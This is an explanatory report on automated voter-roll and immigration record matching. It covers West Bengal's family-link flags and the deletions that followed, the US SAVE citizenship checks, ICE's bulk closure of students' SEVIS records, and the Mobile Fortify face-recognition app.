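| What triggers a flag | Voters flagged | A valid family that triggers it |
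|---|---|---|
| A relative's name differs from the 2002 entry | 5.1 million | The father is "Sheikh" on the old roll and "Sk" on his son's form |
| Six or more voters name the same father | 2.4 million | Six brothers and sisters |
| The father is at least 50 years older | 841,000 | A man has a child at 52 |
| The father is at most 15 years older | 475,000 | A man has a child at 15 |
| The grandfather is at most 40 years older | 300,000 | A man has a son at 19, who has a child at 20 |
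| The voter's name does not fit the recorded sex | 1.29 million | A woman has a name more common among men |

Accounts of the exact limits differ. The Reporters' Collective gives "more than six" voters for one ancestor in one article and "six or more" in another, and puts the largest permitted age gap between parent and child at 45 years, not 50. The Commission has not published the rules, so voters cannot check which version applied to them.

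Most of the flags concerned names. The software converted the Bengali roll into English letters before comparing it with the new forms, but Bengali names have no standard English spelling. Many people in the Oraon tribal community write their surname "Xalxo", but the software turned the Bengali version into "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch, according to The Reporters' Collective. Some surnames also have more than one form, such as Chatterjee and Chattopadhyay. In the northern hills, members of the same family may use "Tshering" and "Shering", or swap one clan name for another. A local official who knows the family could settle such cases quickly.

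The software also misread numbers. Amartya Sen, the Nobel Prize-winning economist, received a notice because the database showed his mother as less than 15 years older than him. The Wire traces the error to the Bengali numeral for 4, which looks like an 8. The Commission corrected it quickly, but few of the nearly 1.1 million other voters flagged because a parent appeared too young could expect the same.

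Some of the flagged age gaps were real. Early motherhood is common in West Bengal, and The Wire cites a national health survey in which nearly 2% of 15-year-old girls had begun childbearing. Child marriage is illegal in India, but people born to such marriages are still entitled to vote.

The Commission defended the limit on children by citing extreme cases, including one in which 389 people had linked themselves to a single voter. No family is that large, and an electoral authority should investigate such a case. But according to Commission data reported by The Wire, only 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, 50 had more than 20 and seven had more than 100. Even if every group were as large as those brackets allow, they would contain about 180,000 voters, less than 8% of the 2.36 million flagged under this rule in The Wire's count. The rest belonged to groups of ten or fewer,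 a plausible number of siblings in an older generation. A few of those groups may have included an impostor, but the rule provided no way to identify which member it was.

Rashid Ahmed, a shopkeeper in the border district of Murshidabad, has five children. The anthropologist Panchali Ray (2026), in *Expense & Queues To Non-Existence*, reports that six voters had named him as their father, and a notice suggested he might be harbouring a Bangladeshi. He has a census receipt and a village council paper, both from around 2011, that list all five children, and he submitted documents for each of them at a hearing in January 2026. In March he found that two of his three sons were no longer on the electoral roll. One of the removed sons had a birth certificate, while a daughter without one remained on the roll. Ahmed had spent more than 3,000 rupees per child on copies, uploads and travel.

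His neighbour Amina Bibi lost her vote because her name is Amina Sheikh in her school papers. She had taken the name Bibi when she married at 15. Her parents appear on the 1995 voter roll.

### From flag to deletion

The published totals are hard to compare because they count different groups on different dates.

| Date | Group | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Flagged for a logical discrepancy | 13.1 million |
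| 16 December 2025 | Left off the draft roll as dead, moved, absent or duplicate | 5.8 million |
| Around the New Year | Still flagged after review | 9.1 to 9.5 million |
| 24 January 2026 | Called to hearings, including unmapped voters | 15 million |
| February to April 2026 | Cases that judges decided | 6 million |
| April 2026 | Ruled eligible by the judges | 3.3 million |
| April 2026 | Ruled ineligible by the judges | 2.7 million |
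| April 2026 | Removed in the whole revision | 9.1 million |

The Wire gives a starting figure of 16.3 million flags. That total may include the unmapped voters, since it equals the sum of 13.1 million and 3.2 million.

Of the 9.1 million people removed, 5.8 million were already missing from the draft roll and judges excluded another 2.7 million. Officials probably removed the remaining nearly 600,000 between the draft and the roll they published on 28 February. Partha Chatterjee, a political scientist writing in The Wire, puts the number of dead, moved, absent and duplicate voters at nearly 6.5 million, which roughly matches the number removed without a judge's ruling. Most of the deletions therefore had ordinary grounds, at least officially, and the dispute over family trees mainly concerns the 2.7 million people judges excluded.

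People outside the Commission cannot trace what happened in the middle of the process. The Commission never explained how it had resolved more than three million flags by early January. Officials then told journalists that 2.4 million flagged voters would receive notices, but three weeks later they had prepared 15 million notices for flagged and unmapped voters together. The reduction from these 15 million notices to the 6 million cases that reached judges is also undocumented. Presumably local officials cleared the other voters at or after their hearings.

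### Notices signed in bulk

Under Indian law, an Electoral Registration Officer in each constituency has the power to revise the roll. When the Trinamool Congress challenged the hearings in the Supreme Court, the Commission replied that it did not generate notices automatically. It said registration officers signed each notice after considering the case, using information from the officials who visit voters at home.

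The Reporters' Collective, however, found that one registration officer in Kolkata and another in Nadia district, each with a few deputies, were signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. To sign 4,000 in an eight-hour day, one person could spend about seven seconds on each notice, and four people sharing the work could spend about half a minute. A senior election official in the state told the journalists that an officer would open the Commission's application, see how many notices it had generated for an area, and give the command to print them. He said that whether this amounted to applying one's mind was "a question of degree". The Commission did not answer the journalists' questions.

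Unnamed Commission sources told reporters that local staff could drop trivial cases, but the staff had no written instructions on what evidence would clear a flag. District officials had asked for instructions and not received them. One official who delivers notices said he served them on everyone, even for a difference of one syllable, because he did not want to take the risk. Another thought half the voters summoned in his area could have stayed at home. Without written rules, staff may get into trouble for clearing the wrong person but not for calling a valid voter to a hearing.

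On 29 December, two days after the first notices went to unmapped voters, West Bengal's election office wrote to district officials admitting "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 roll into a data file. Officials could then excuse an unmapped voter whose family appeared on the paper copy. A senior state official told the Collective that nobody had tested the digitised rolls and that their accuracy might be 95% or 60%.

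### Who lost the vote

Family size and age at marriage vary between communities, so fixed limits on them affect some communities more than others. Across districts, The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 between the Muslim share of the population and flags for too many siblings, and one of 0.64 between the tribal share and flags for a young parent. These figures describe districts, not individual voters, and larger families would produce the first correlation even if nobody at the Commission had intended it. The Wire suggests that the rules were chosen for political reasons, but correlations cannot establish that.

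Comparing the two tests gives more cause for suspicion. In Murshidabad and Malda, border districts with Muslim majorities, only about 2% of voters had failed the first test, which required them to link themselves to the 2002 roll. The figure was nearly 10% in areas with many Matuas, a Hindu community with roots in Bangladesh that has largely supported the BJP. Yet The Wire reports that after the Commission added its second test, Murshidabad and Malda received the most hearing notices. The Reporters' Collective also found that the new flags were concentrated in Muslim-majority districts where few voters had failed the first test.

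Muslims make up 27% of the state's population and 34% of all deletions, according to Ray. The overall figure probably understates the effect of the family rules, because most deletions were for death, absence or a change of address. At the judges' stage, 455,000 people lost their place on the roll in Murshidabad and 325,000 in Malda. The Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, found that women made up 61.8% of those deleted or sent to the judges. Many women change their surname at marriage and have few papers that connect them to their parents. The revision hurt more than just the BJP's opponents. Partha Chatterjee notes that thousands of Matuas also lost their votes for lack of documents.

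### Whether the software is AI

As far as anyone outside the Commission can tell, the software that flagged these voters was a rule-based system, so "AI" is a poor name for it. Machine learning may have helped to read the old Bengali pages and convert the names, since modern programs for both jobs often use it, but the Commission has not disclosed which programs it used.

In 2018 the Commission introduced machine-learning software that looked for duplicate voters by comparing names, relatives, addresses, ages and photographs. In November 2025, according to The Reporters' Collective, it told the Supreme Court that the results had been unreliable, that many suspected duplicates were different people, and that it had last used the software in 2023. Within weeks it was using the family rules, which were also untested and also produced large numbers of false flags. Abandoning the older software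 left some duplicates in place. When the journalists ran their own search on Bihar's new roll and checked cases on the ground, they found people who were still registered twice.

### The Supreme Court and the April election

The Supreme Court let the revision continue but changed who decided the disputed cases. On 20 February 2026, citing a lack of trust between the state government and the Commission, it asked the Calcutta High Court to provide some 600 serving and former judges. They had until early April, when the roll closed for the election, to decide six million cases. Each judge had about 10,000, or more than 200 a day. According to Partha Chatterjee, many judges gave perfunctory reasons for a deletion or none at all.

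Justice Joymalya Bagchi said at a hearing on 13 April that getting 70% of the decisions right would be a good achievement in the circumstances. At that rate, 1.8 million of the six million decisions would be wrong. The court relied on 19 appellate tribunals, staffed by retired High Court judges, to correct the mistakes, but voting was to begin ten days after the hearing.

Lawyers asked the court to let people with pending appeals vote, but Chief Justice Surya Kant refused. He said that if the court allowed this, it would also have to suspend the votes of people whom the revision had included. He seems to have meant that an undecided appeal should not change anyone's position, whichever side had filed it. This is partly reasonable, because opponents could also appeal against voters who had stayed on the roll. But the people asking to vote were in a different position, because they had been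 on the roll in 2024 and had just lost their place through an official process that the court itself expected to make many mistakes. Letting them vote would have allowed some ineligible people to take part in one election, while refusing kept out every eligible voter whose appeal was still pending.

On 16 April the court allowed anyone who won an appeal at least two days before polling in their area to vote. It also asked for quick decisions in a few cases, including those of two candidates and of a grandson of Nandalal Bose, the artist who supervised the illustration of India's original constitution. All of them turned out to be eligible. Thirteen other petitioners had lost their places on the roll despite submitting valid passports, and the judges sent them to the tribunals.

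### What happened to the appeals

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, about 2% of the total. The voter ended up on the roll in 75,443 of them, or 91%, according to official figures from a freedom-of-information reply, reported in Arna Chatterjee's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far*. In September the Commission told the Supreme Court that the tribunals had disposed of 102,231 of the 3,820,683 appeals filed, according to The New Indian Express' *37.18 lakh electoral roll appeals still pending before tribunals, EC tells SC* (2026).

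Excluded voters filed 2.2 million of these appeals, and the other 1.6 million challenged voters who had stayed on the roll, according to Debby Jain (2026) in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*. The state's Chief Electoral Officer filed some of the challenges. If each challenge concerns a different voter whom the judges had cleared, nearly half of the 3.3 million cleared voters now face an appeal.

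The 91% figure is strong evidence that the process removed many eligible people, but it would be wrong to apply it to all 2.7 million, because tribunals may have taken the best documented cases first and some of the 75,443 may be voters who were already on the roll and defeated a challenge. Even if only half of the 2.2 million excluded voters who appealed were eligible, 1.1 million people missed an election in which they had a right to vote.

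At about 100,000 decisions in six months, the tribunals would need around 11 years to decide the excluded voters' appeals alone. In October some of these voters returned to the Supreme Court, saying that judges had removed them without notice or a reasoned order (Jain, 2026, *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*). City elections were approaching in Kolkata and neighbouring Howrah. On 23 November the court told the tribunals to hear excluded voters' appeals before the others and ordered the Commission to add tribunals (Debayan Roy, *Supreme Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list*). Counsel for the voters said that more than 200,000 people in Kolkata were still off the roll.

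A deleted voter can also apply again as if registering for the first time. The Commission received 3.4 million applications to join the roll between mid-December and early August, though many came from people who had never been on it. A petitioner from the Congress party told the court that voters had filed 964,000 such applications before the February roll, which contained only about 182,000 additions.

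### Whether an election body may test citizenship

The challengers in the main case against the SIR included the Association for Democratic Reforms, a group that campaigns for cleaner elections, and several opposition members of parliament. They argued that the Commission was indirectly testing citizenship, as Assam had done, and making existing voters prove their status again, according to Newslaundry's *SC upholds SIR, says ‘it advances free and fair election’* (2026). They said only the central government can decide who is a citizen.

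In *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (27 May 2026), the Supreme Court of India rejected the challenge to the electoral roll revision in Bihar. It held that the Commission may look into citizenship only to decide who belongs on the roll. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court upholds validity of SIR of electoral rolls* quotes the judges as saying that officials must respect a presumption in favour of people already on the roll. If the Commission removes someone over doubtful citizenship, it must refer the case to the central government within four weeks, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court Upholds Bihar Electoral Roll Revision*.

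The Commission's side has a good legal argument. Only citizens may vote in India, so whoever prepares the roll must be able to refuse non-citizens. *The Law Is on ECI's Side*, by Siddharth Singh, defends the revision as the correction of a voter list, even though it has removed 130 million names nationwide.

The presumption in favour of existing voters is harder to see in West Bengal. The Commission treated millions of long-time voters as doubtful because of a spelling or a large family, and made them supply the proof. The ruling also came after West Bengal had voted. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholars, points out that Bihar had already voted and formed a new government.

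The judges have since repeated that being removed from the voter roll does not end anyone's citizenship. In August they said that deletion does not by itself take away a citizen's other rights, according to *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss* (Jain, 2026). Employers and lenders do not always draw that distinction. Partha Chatterjee mentions reports of employers threatening to dismiss workers who were off the roll, and of a domestic worker who learned that she would lose an approved housing loan. In November counsel told the court that deleted voters might also have trouble getting subsidised food. Justice Bagchi replied that the case was only about the voter roll, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals*.

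Deleting a voter can also start a citizenship case. Sourabh Roy, in *How SIR can start a citizenship determination process it cannot decide*, argues that removing a voter over doubtful citizenship creates a first official record of suspicion. If the government takes up the referral, the Immigration and Foreigners Act of 2025 requires the person to prove that they are not a foreigner, as people before Assam's tribunals must. This is harder in West Bengal when the file gives no reason for the deletion. A woman with such a file cannot tell whether she lost her vote because of her surname or because an official doubted her citizenship, so she does not know which accusation to prepare for.

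## Record matching in the United States: voters' citizenship and students' status

The United States has no national list of citizens for election offices to check. People who register to vote usually just swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens. In 2025 the federal government tried to fill this gap with records that agencies had collected for other purposes. That spring, immigration officials also ran foreign students' names through a police index and closed thousands of the students' records.

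Both systems mainly match records using fixed rules. Neither relied on a machine-learning model to decide who was a citizen or which students should lose their records. Most known errors came from outdated entries and from officials who acted on a match before checking what it meant.

### From benefits check to voter check

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, or SAVE, in 1986 to let agencies check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for public benefits. For nearly four decades, it mainly searched the immigration records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its predecessor (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Officials looked up one person at a time and normally needed that person's immigration number. Voter registration forms do not collect this number, and people born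 in the United States rarely have one, so SAVE could not check a whole voter roll.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. By May, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, had connected the system to Social Security records and allowed bulk searches. A senior USCIS official said on a recorded call that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. USCIS later added passport data.

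*Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026) gives the government's account of how a bulk query works, and the attached court ruling adds some details.

1. A state official uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE sends the data to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether the number, name and birth date each match its file. It also returns a citizenship code and any record of death.
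3. If the Social Security file lists the person as a citizen, the search ends and the state gets that answer.
4. If it does not, and either the state or Social Security has an immigration number for the person, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst then reviews any case that is still unconfirmed.
5. The state receives a status, such as citizen or lawful permanent resident, or a request for more information. If SAVE has not confirmed citizenship, the state is supposed to ask the voter for proof.

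The fourth step often fails because an immigration number is missing. SAVE then prompts the state to supply one, which the state probably does not have.

### Why SAVE misreads naturalised citizens

Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. Their Social Security file records their status when they get the number, and they do not have to report a later change until they need a replacement card or claim a benefit. The Social Security Administration warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but might be out of date for other uses. An outdated entry seldom affects a pension, but it can make a naturalised voter look like a noncitizen.

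In these cases, SAVE identifies the right person but relies on outdated information about them. Better name matching would not help, just as better fingerprint matching would not have helped the Kenyans whom officials found in refugee records.

DHS has better information because USCIS handles naturalisation. But a USCIS employee told Missouri officials that SAVE could not search some of the most accurate records without an immigration number, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Voters cannot always fix the problem themselves either. The D.C. Circuit said that one member of the League of Women Voters tried and failed to update their Social Security record before the November 2025 elections.

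Other citizens have never had a document that would correct the file. The Washington Times (2026) reports that common errors involve people born abroad as US citizens who never obtained an official record of their citizenship, and people who became citizens automatically as children through a parent. Government databases may still list the second group as green card holders.

### What the counties found

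In November 2025 SAVE flagged 74 voters in Boone County, Missouri. The county clerk, Brianna Lennon, saw from the registration forms that one of her staff had helped the second man on the list register at his naturalisation ceremony. More than half of the 74 turned out to be citizens.

Missouri had used SAVE to check some 6,000 voters whom it already had reason to doubt. The state then told county officials to bar the flagged voters from voting while it checked the results. The election board in the city of St. Louis refused on its lawyer's advice, and about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state's House of Representatives that there were better ways to find noncitizens. In January 2026, after DHS gained access to passport data, the state sent out shorter lists and told clerks to restore the voters it had flagged by mistake.

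Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens" in October 2025. State officials passed the names to the counties without checking them. Some counties looked for proof of citizenship in driving licence records, some sent letters straight away, and others waited for instructions. The standard letter gave voters 30 days to prove their citizenship. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had become a citizen as a teenager more than ten years earlier, received the letter, and Texas cancelled his registration, as Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports.

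| County | Voters flagged | Flags later found wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | At least 12 | At least 14% |

The Missouri figures are the numbers of voters who dropped off the list in January. The Travis County figure comes from a county filing to DHS. In December 2025 the county had known of only 11 voters on its list who had already proved their citizenship to the state's licensing agency.

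These numbers depend heavily on who answers a letter, as the results in Denton County show. Of the voters flagged there, 12 proved they were citizens. Election workers had registered another 14 even though they had written on their registration forms that they were not citizens. Nobody had established the status of the other 58, so the share of the county's flags that were wrong could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 58 is a citizen, to 83%, if all of them are. The county's elections administrator removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, though he suspected that most of those on the list were citizens.

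These counties may have higher error rates than average, because clerks and journalists are more likely to notice a list full of mistakes. In the 97 Texas counties that had checked their flags and shared data with ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, slightly more than 5% of flagged voters had proved to be citizens by early 2026. Later checks raised the Texas figure to more than a fifth (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*).

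SAVE does find ineligible people. Putterman (2026) reports that officials in Polk County, Florida, which has about 445,000 registered voters, confirmed and removed 69 noncitizens in a year. But seven states with a total of about 35 million registered voters reported only about 4,200 flags, or about 0.01% of voters, and that count includes citizens flagged by mistake. These results are inconsistent with Trump's claim that millions of noncitizens are on the rolls.

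### What an accuracy rate hides

USCIS told Congress in 2026 that it had lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%. Actual accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. The agency said that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced staff. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the system, told The Washington Times she was "pretty happy with that for a government program".

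However, the 98% is only the share of manual checks in which USCIS staff reached the right answer. It excludes the tens of millions of voters whom the software confirmed automatically. It also does not measure how many flagged voters are really noncitizens, which a county clerk with a list needs to know.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE in December 2026. It found that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and that at least 22% of those people were citizens. Out of every million voters, that makes 180 flags, about 40 of them wrong. The same result can be stated in two very different ways:

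- SAVE avoided wrongly flagging 99.996% of voters.
- At least 22% of its flags were wrong.

The first figure is so high because very few people on voter rolls are noncitizens. If the other 140 flagged people are all noncitizens and SAVE missed none, a program that declared every voter a citizen without checking any records would be right about 99.986% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore barely distinguishes SAVE from such a program.

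Most of the errors also fall on citizens born abroad, while people born in the United States face almost no risk. If one voter in ten were naturalised and all the errors fell on them, about one naturalised voter in 2,500 would be wrongly flagged, which is ten times the average but still a small risk for any one person.

By the summer of 2026, SAVE had confirmed more than 65 million voters as citizens and flagged 28,635, according to Sauer. If 22% of those flags were wrong, about 6,300 citizens were wrongly flagged nationwide. The federal flagging rate is more than twice the rate the think tank found, possibly because the two counts cover different states or different stages of checking.

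The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE is useful for confirming that people are citizens but unreliable as evidence that someone is not. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, reports that the study found SAVE valuable as an initial screen. That seems right, because SAVE can narrow a roll of a million names to 180 that deserve a closer look. This saves clerks a lot of work, as long as someone checks those names before suspending anybody's vote.

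### Nevada: from 16,000 to 185

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that more than 250,000 noncitizens were illegally registered to vote in California, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Nevada. None of the four states had used SAVE. The department reviewed their public voter files instead, according to its *Preventing Alien Voting*.

For Nevada, DHS gave a figure of 15,903 voters. Nevada's secretary of state, Aguilar, writes in *Response Letter* (2026) that DHS told the state 8,576 of these voters matched a noncitizen in its files on name, birth date, address and Social Security number. In August, federal officials described a different comparison, using names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers from the public voter file. They called the original figure "the ceiling" and said staff still had to review each voter by hand. A day later they sent the state a list of 185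 voters, as NPR's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026) reports.

USCIS denied that it had cut its estimate to 185. According to Mueller (2026), in *Trump admin quietly walks back claim of 16K noncitizens voting in Nevada*, the agency said more than 14,000 names were still under review, including 6,200 awaiting a final check. This fairly describes an unfinished investigation, but DHS had published the initial number as a finding. NPR (2026) notes that such counts usually shrink once investigators discover how many of the people have since become citizens.

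Nevada could not properly check even the 185 voters without their names and birth dates. DHS refused to give their names or the details it had matched, and supplied only voter numbers. The state's records indicated that the voters with those numbers were citizens. But Nevada had recently merged its county voter lists, so two people in different counties could share a number, and the state might have been looking at the wrong people, according to Neugeboren (2026), in *185 noncitizen voters flagged by Trump admin in Nevada are likely citizens*.

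Noncitizens sometimes get onto voter rolls in larger numbers. New Jersey removed 6,600 in July 2026 after a software glitch, and an initial investigation found that 400 had voted. The case shows why states want a reliable check, but it does not support DHS's figure for Nevada, which came from a separate comparison.

### The government's defence

Sauer, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, argues that when the government cannot confirm a person's citizenship, SAVE reports only that to the state and never classifies the person as a noncitizen. DHS's agreements require states to seek further proof and to give voters notice and a hearing, or whatever process the law provides, before removing them from the rolls. On this view, Texas is responsible if it cancels a citizen's registration.

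The agreements contain those safeguards, and a state that ignores them deserves blame. But DHS has also treated flags as grounds for suspicion. By March 2026 it had referred more than 20,000 names to its own investigators, according to The Washington Times. It would have had little reason to refer so many if a flag meant only that a file was incomplete. The investigations have produced few cases. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Minnesota obtained records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution.

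The government's other main argument is that the 2025 changes improved SAVE. The old version could not confirm most citizens at all, so Sauer calls it counterintuitive that an improvement could harm voters. But a check can become more accurate and still do more harm in total. Texas could not have looked up 18 million people under the old system, because it did not have their immigration numbers. The new system makes fewer errors per search but runs tens of millions more searches, including on naturalised citizens whom nobody had reason to question before.

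Earlier, cruder checks did worse. In 2024 Alabama made 3,251 voters inactive, having identified them partly by whether DHS had once issued them noncitizen numbers, and later admitted that at least 2,074 were eligible, according to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*. States that stop using SAVE may return to such methods.

### The lawsuits and the fight over the rolls

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025, arguing that the government had combined records that federal law requires it to keep separate. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 after public alarm over a proposed national data centre. A separate law restricts the disclosure of Social Security numbers.

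On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the expanded SAVE was unlawful and set it aside for every state. She found that it broke both laws and that DHS had given the public no chance to comment before launching it. DHS had acknowledged in internal documents that the system did not comply with the Privacy Act and that weak Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results".

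USCIS switched off the new features, but another court soon made it restore some of them for Florida and three other states. Those states had sued earlier because the old SAVE was too limited, and the federal government had settled by promising to keep bulk searches and searches by Social Security number. A judge in Florida enforced that promise in July. Because of the settlement, the government could no longer remove those features everywhere without breaking an agreement.

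In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. The Supreme Court then voted six to three to let the expanded system run while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The Supreme Court's decision came too late to affect the November elections much, because federal law restricts systematic removals from the voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. The government argues that this limit does not protect noncitizens, and the Supreme Court has agreed to decide that question.

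These cases stem from a dispute over who controls the voter rolls. States run elections and keep the lists, while the federal government holds most of the evidence about immigration and citizenship. The Justice Department told states to hand over their rolls and sued many that did not fully comply. DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin threatened election officials with fines and prison if they did not respond adequately to federal information. Republican officials in many states welcomed SAVE. Kansas's secretary of state, Scott Schwab, who had once doubted that noncitizen voting was a significant problem, told Congress that SAVE was one of the most important tools states had (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

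Many programmes besides voter checks now depend on the expanded SAVE system, so a final ruling against it would disrupt them too. Federal agencies had sent it more than 298 million requests by the summer of 2026, and the Department of Transportation requires states to use it before issuing commercial driving licences.

### After the November 2026 elections

Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, the search for noncitizen voters had not led to any purge large enough to affect the result, as News From The States (2026) reported in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near*. On election day, Mullin said DHS would search "voting logs" for noncitizens after the vote (Hutzler, 2026, *Mullin says Trump admin will comb 'voting logs' to hunt for noncitizens*). Democrats won control of Congress, but Trump and his allies plan to pursue fraud cases in 2027, according to *Trump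 and his allies lost on Election Day* (Nissenbaum, 2026).

As a replacement, the Bipartisan Policy Center has suggested that Congress pass a law adding citizenship checks to Help America Vote Verification, a system that election offices have been able to use since 2004 to verify new voters' Social Security numbers. A clear law would settle much of the argument about authority, but it would not update the Social Security file of someone who naturalised ten years ago. Congress would therefore also need to have USCIS report each new citizen to Social Security.

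### Foreign students and the police index

The second case concerns the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), a database that colleges share with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. A SEVIS record shows whether a foreign student is enrolled and following the conditions of their stay. Colleges normally prompt changes to a record, for example by reporting that a student has dropped out.

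In spring 2025 ICE looked for students to remove. Officials ran about 1.3 million names against the National Crime Information Center, an FBI index that police use to look people up. The search produced about 16,000 hits, which staff narrowed to about 6,400 students. ICE then closed thousands of records in SEVIS, the federal database of foreign students, without a hearing, and many students learned of it from their colleges.

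A person can appear in the index without a conviction, for example because police arrested them but never charged them, or because a prosecutor dropped the case. A search by name can also return the wrong person, which is one reason to narrow the hits. But a correct match could be just as misleading, as a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* in Washington showed on 29 April 2025. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, had faced a reckless driving charge in 2018 that was dismissed. His name was on a spreadsheet of 734 students, and within a day of receiving it, an official ordered all their records closed. Judge Ana Reyes concluded that nobody had looked at the cases one by one, and said the trouble could have been avoided if someone had "taken a beat".

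The government has a reasonable interest in knowing whether a foreign student has committed a serious crime, and some convictions end the right to stay. But officials used the index to decide students' status, when they could have used it to choose which files to read.

Government lawyers argued in several cases that closing a SEVIS record does not end a student's legal status. This may be correct in law, but colleges could not safely rely on it. Many colleges told students to stop working or attending classes, and some students left the country because they feared arrest.

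The published counts differ because they describe different stages:

| Count | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 16,000 | Hits in the police index |
| About 6,400 | Students left after officials narrowed the hits |
| More than 4,700 | SEVIS records closed since January 2025, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association in April |
| More than 1,800 | Students whose colleges or lawyers had reported a lost visa or record, according to the news site Inside Higher Ed |

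The figure of 6,400 is therefore the number of people singled out, which is probably higher than the number of records closed. The lowest figure leaves out students whose colleges said nothing publicly. The figure of 4,700 seems closest to the number of records closed, though it may include some closed for reasons unrelated to the police search.

### How the records came back

Students sued across the country, and judges in dozens of cases ordered ICE to restore their records temporarily. Most of these orders covered only the plaintiffs. On 25 April 2025, as more orders arrived daily, government lawyers announced that ICE would reactivate the records, including those of students who had not sued, while it wrote a new policy. Within days, ICE issued guidance that let it close a record when the State Department revoked a student's visa. In May, Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California,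 barred the government from arresting students anywhere in the country on the basis of the earlier terminations while the case continued.

### Whether one correction can repair a whole system

Supporters of automation can find this encouraging. When one rule makes the same mistake thousands of times, correcting the rule should repair every case at once, whereas mistakes made separately by thousands of officials have to be found and reversed one by one.

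The student restoration partly supports this. ICE had closed the records in bulk for one recorded reason, so it could find and reopen them in bulk. Thousands of students got their records back within weeks, without having to prove anything individually. In West Bengal, by contrast, tribunals that reviewed deleted voters one at a time had decided only about 2% of appeals after several months. Similarly to the student case, when USCIS added passport data to SAVE, the list of flagged voters in St. Louis County shrank from 691 names to 133, and most of the wrongly flagged voters did not have to send in a document.

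But restoring the students' records took dozens of lawsuits rather than one ruling, brought by people who could find a lawyer quickly, and then the government had to stop defending the terminations. If it had fought each case, the records of students who had not sued could have stayed closed for months. Courts have had less power to help people who have not sued since June 2025, when the Supreme Court limited judges' use of nationwide injunctions. The Court left open whether judges can set aside an agency's policy for everyone, as Sooknanan later did with SAVE.

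Correcting a central database also changes only that database. Reopening a SEVIS record did not restore a visa that the State Department had revoked, so a student who had gone home could not simply fly back. Nor did it make up for lost wages or missed classes. Errors that have already spread beyond SAVE likewise limit what a ruling on it can do. Four League members in Texas, all naturalised citizens, received letters because of their old Social Security records. Two sent proof and stayed on the roll, and Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two. Sooknanan's ruling switched off the expanded system in most of the country but, as Sauer points out, did not require Texas to put those two voters back on the roll.

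The argument works best when every case has the same flaw and one office controls all the consequences. Outdated citizenship codes meet only the first condition. USCIS can correct its answer for every naturalised voter in one update, but each state then has to find the people it removed from its rolls because of the old answer, and some of them will not know they were removed until they try to vote.

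## Face recognition as proof of status in US immigration enforcement

Since 2025, officers of ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, have carried Mobile Fortify, a phone app that matches faces on the street within seconds. An agent photographs someone, and the app can return a name and an immigration record. Machine learning matters much more here than in SAVE, the voter citizenship check, because face recognition uses a learned model. The immigration details come from ordinary database entries, which can be wrong even when the software has found the right face.

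### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE described the process in an internal privacy assessment, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by Just Futures Law, a legal group critical of the app, also describes what agents see on the screen.

1. An agent takes a picture of a person's face.
2. The app sends it to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which CBP developed to recognise travellers at airports and border crossings.
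3. Software from NEC, a Japanese company, compares the picture with photographs in government databases, including ones from passports, visa applications and earlier border crossings.
4. If no face matches, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search the department's main biometric database for the prints.
5. If there is a match, the app displays details such as a name, birth date, nationality, immigration number, possible visa overstay or deportation order.
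6. DHS keeps the new picture for 15 years, whether or not it matched anyone.

If the search finds nothing, the agent learns little about the person's legal status. The person could be a citizen who has never had a passport, or someone who crossed the border unseen.

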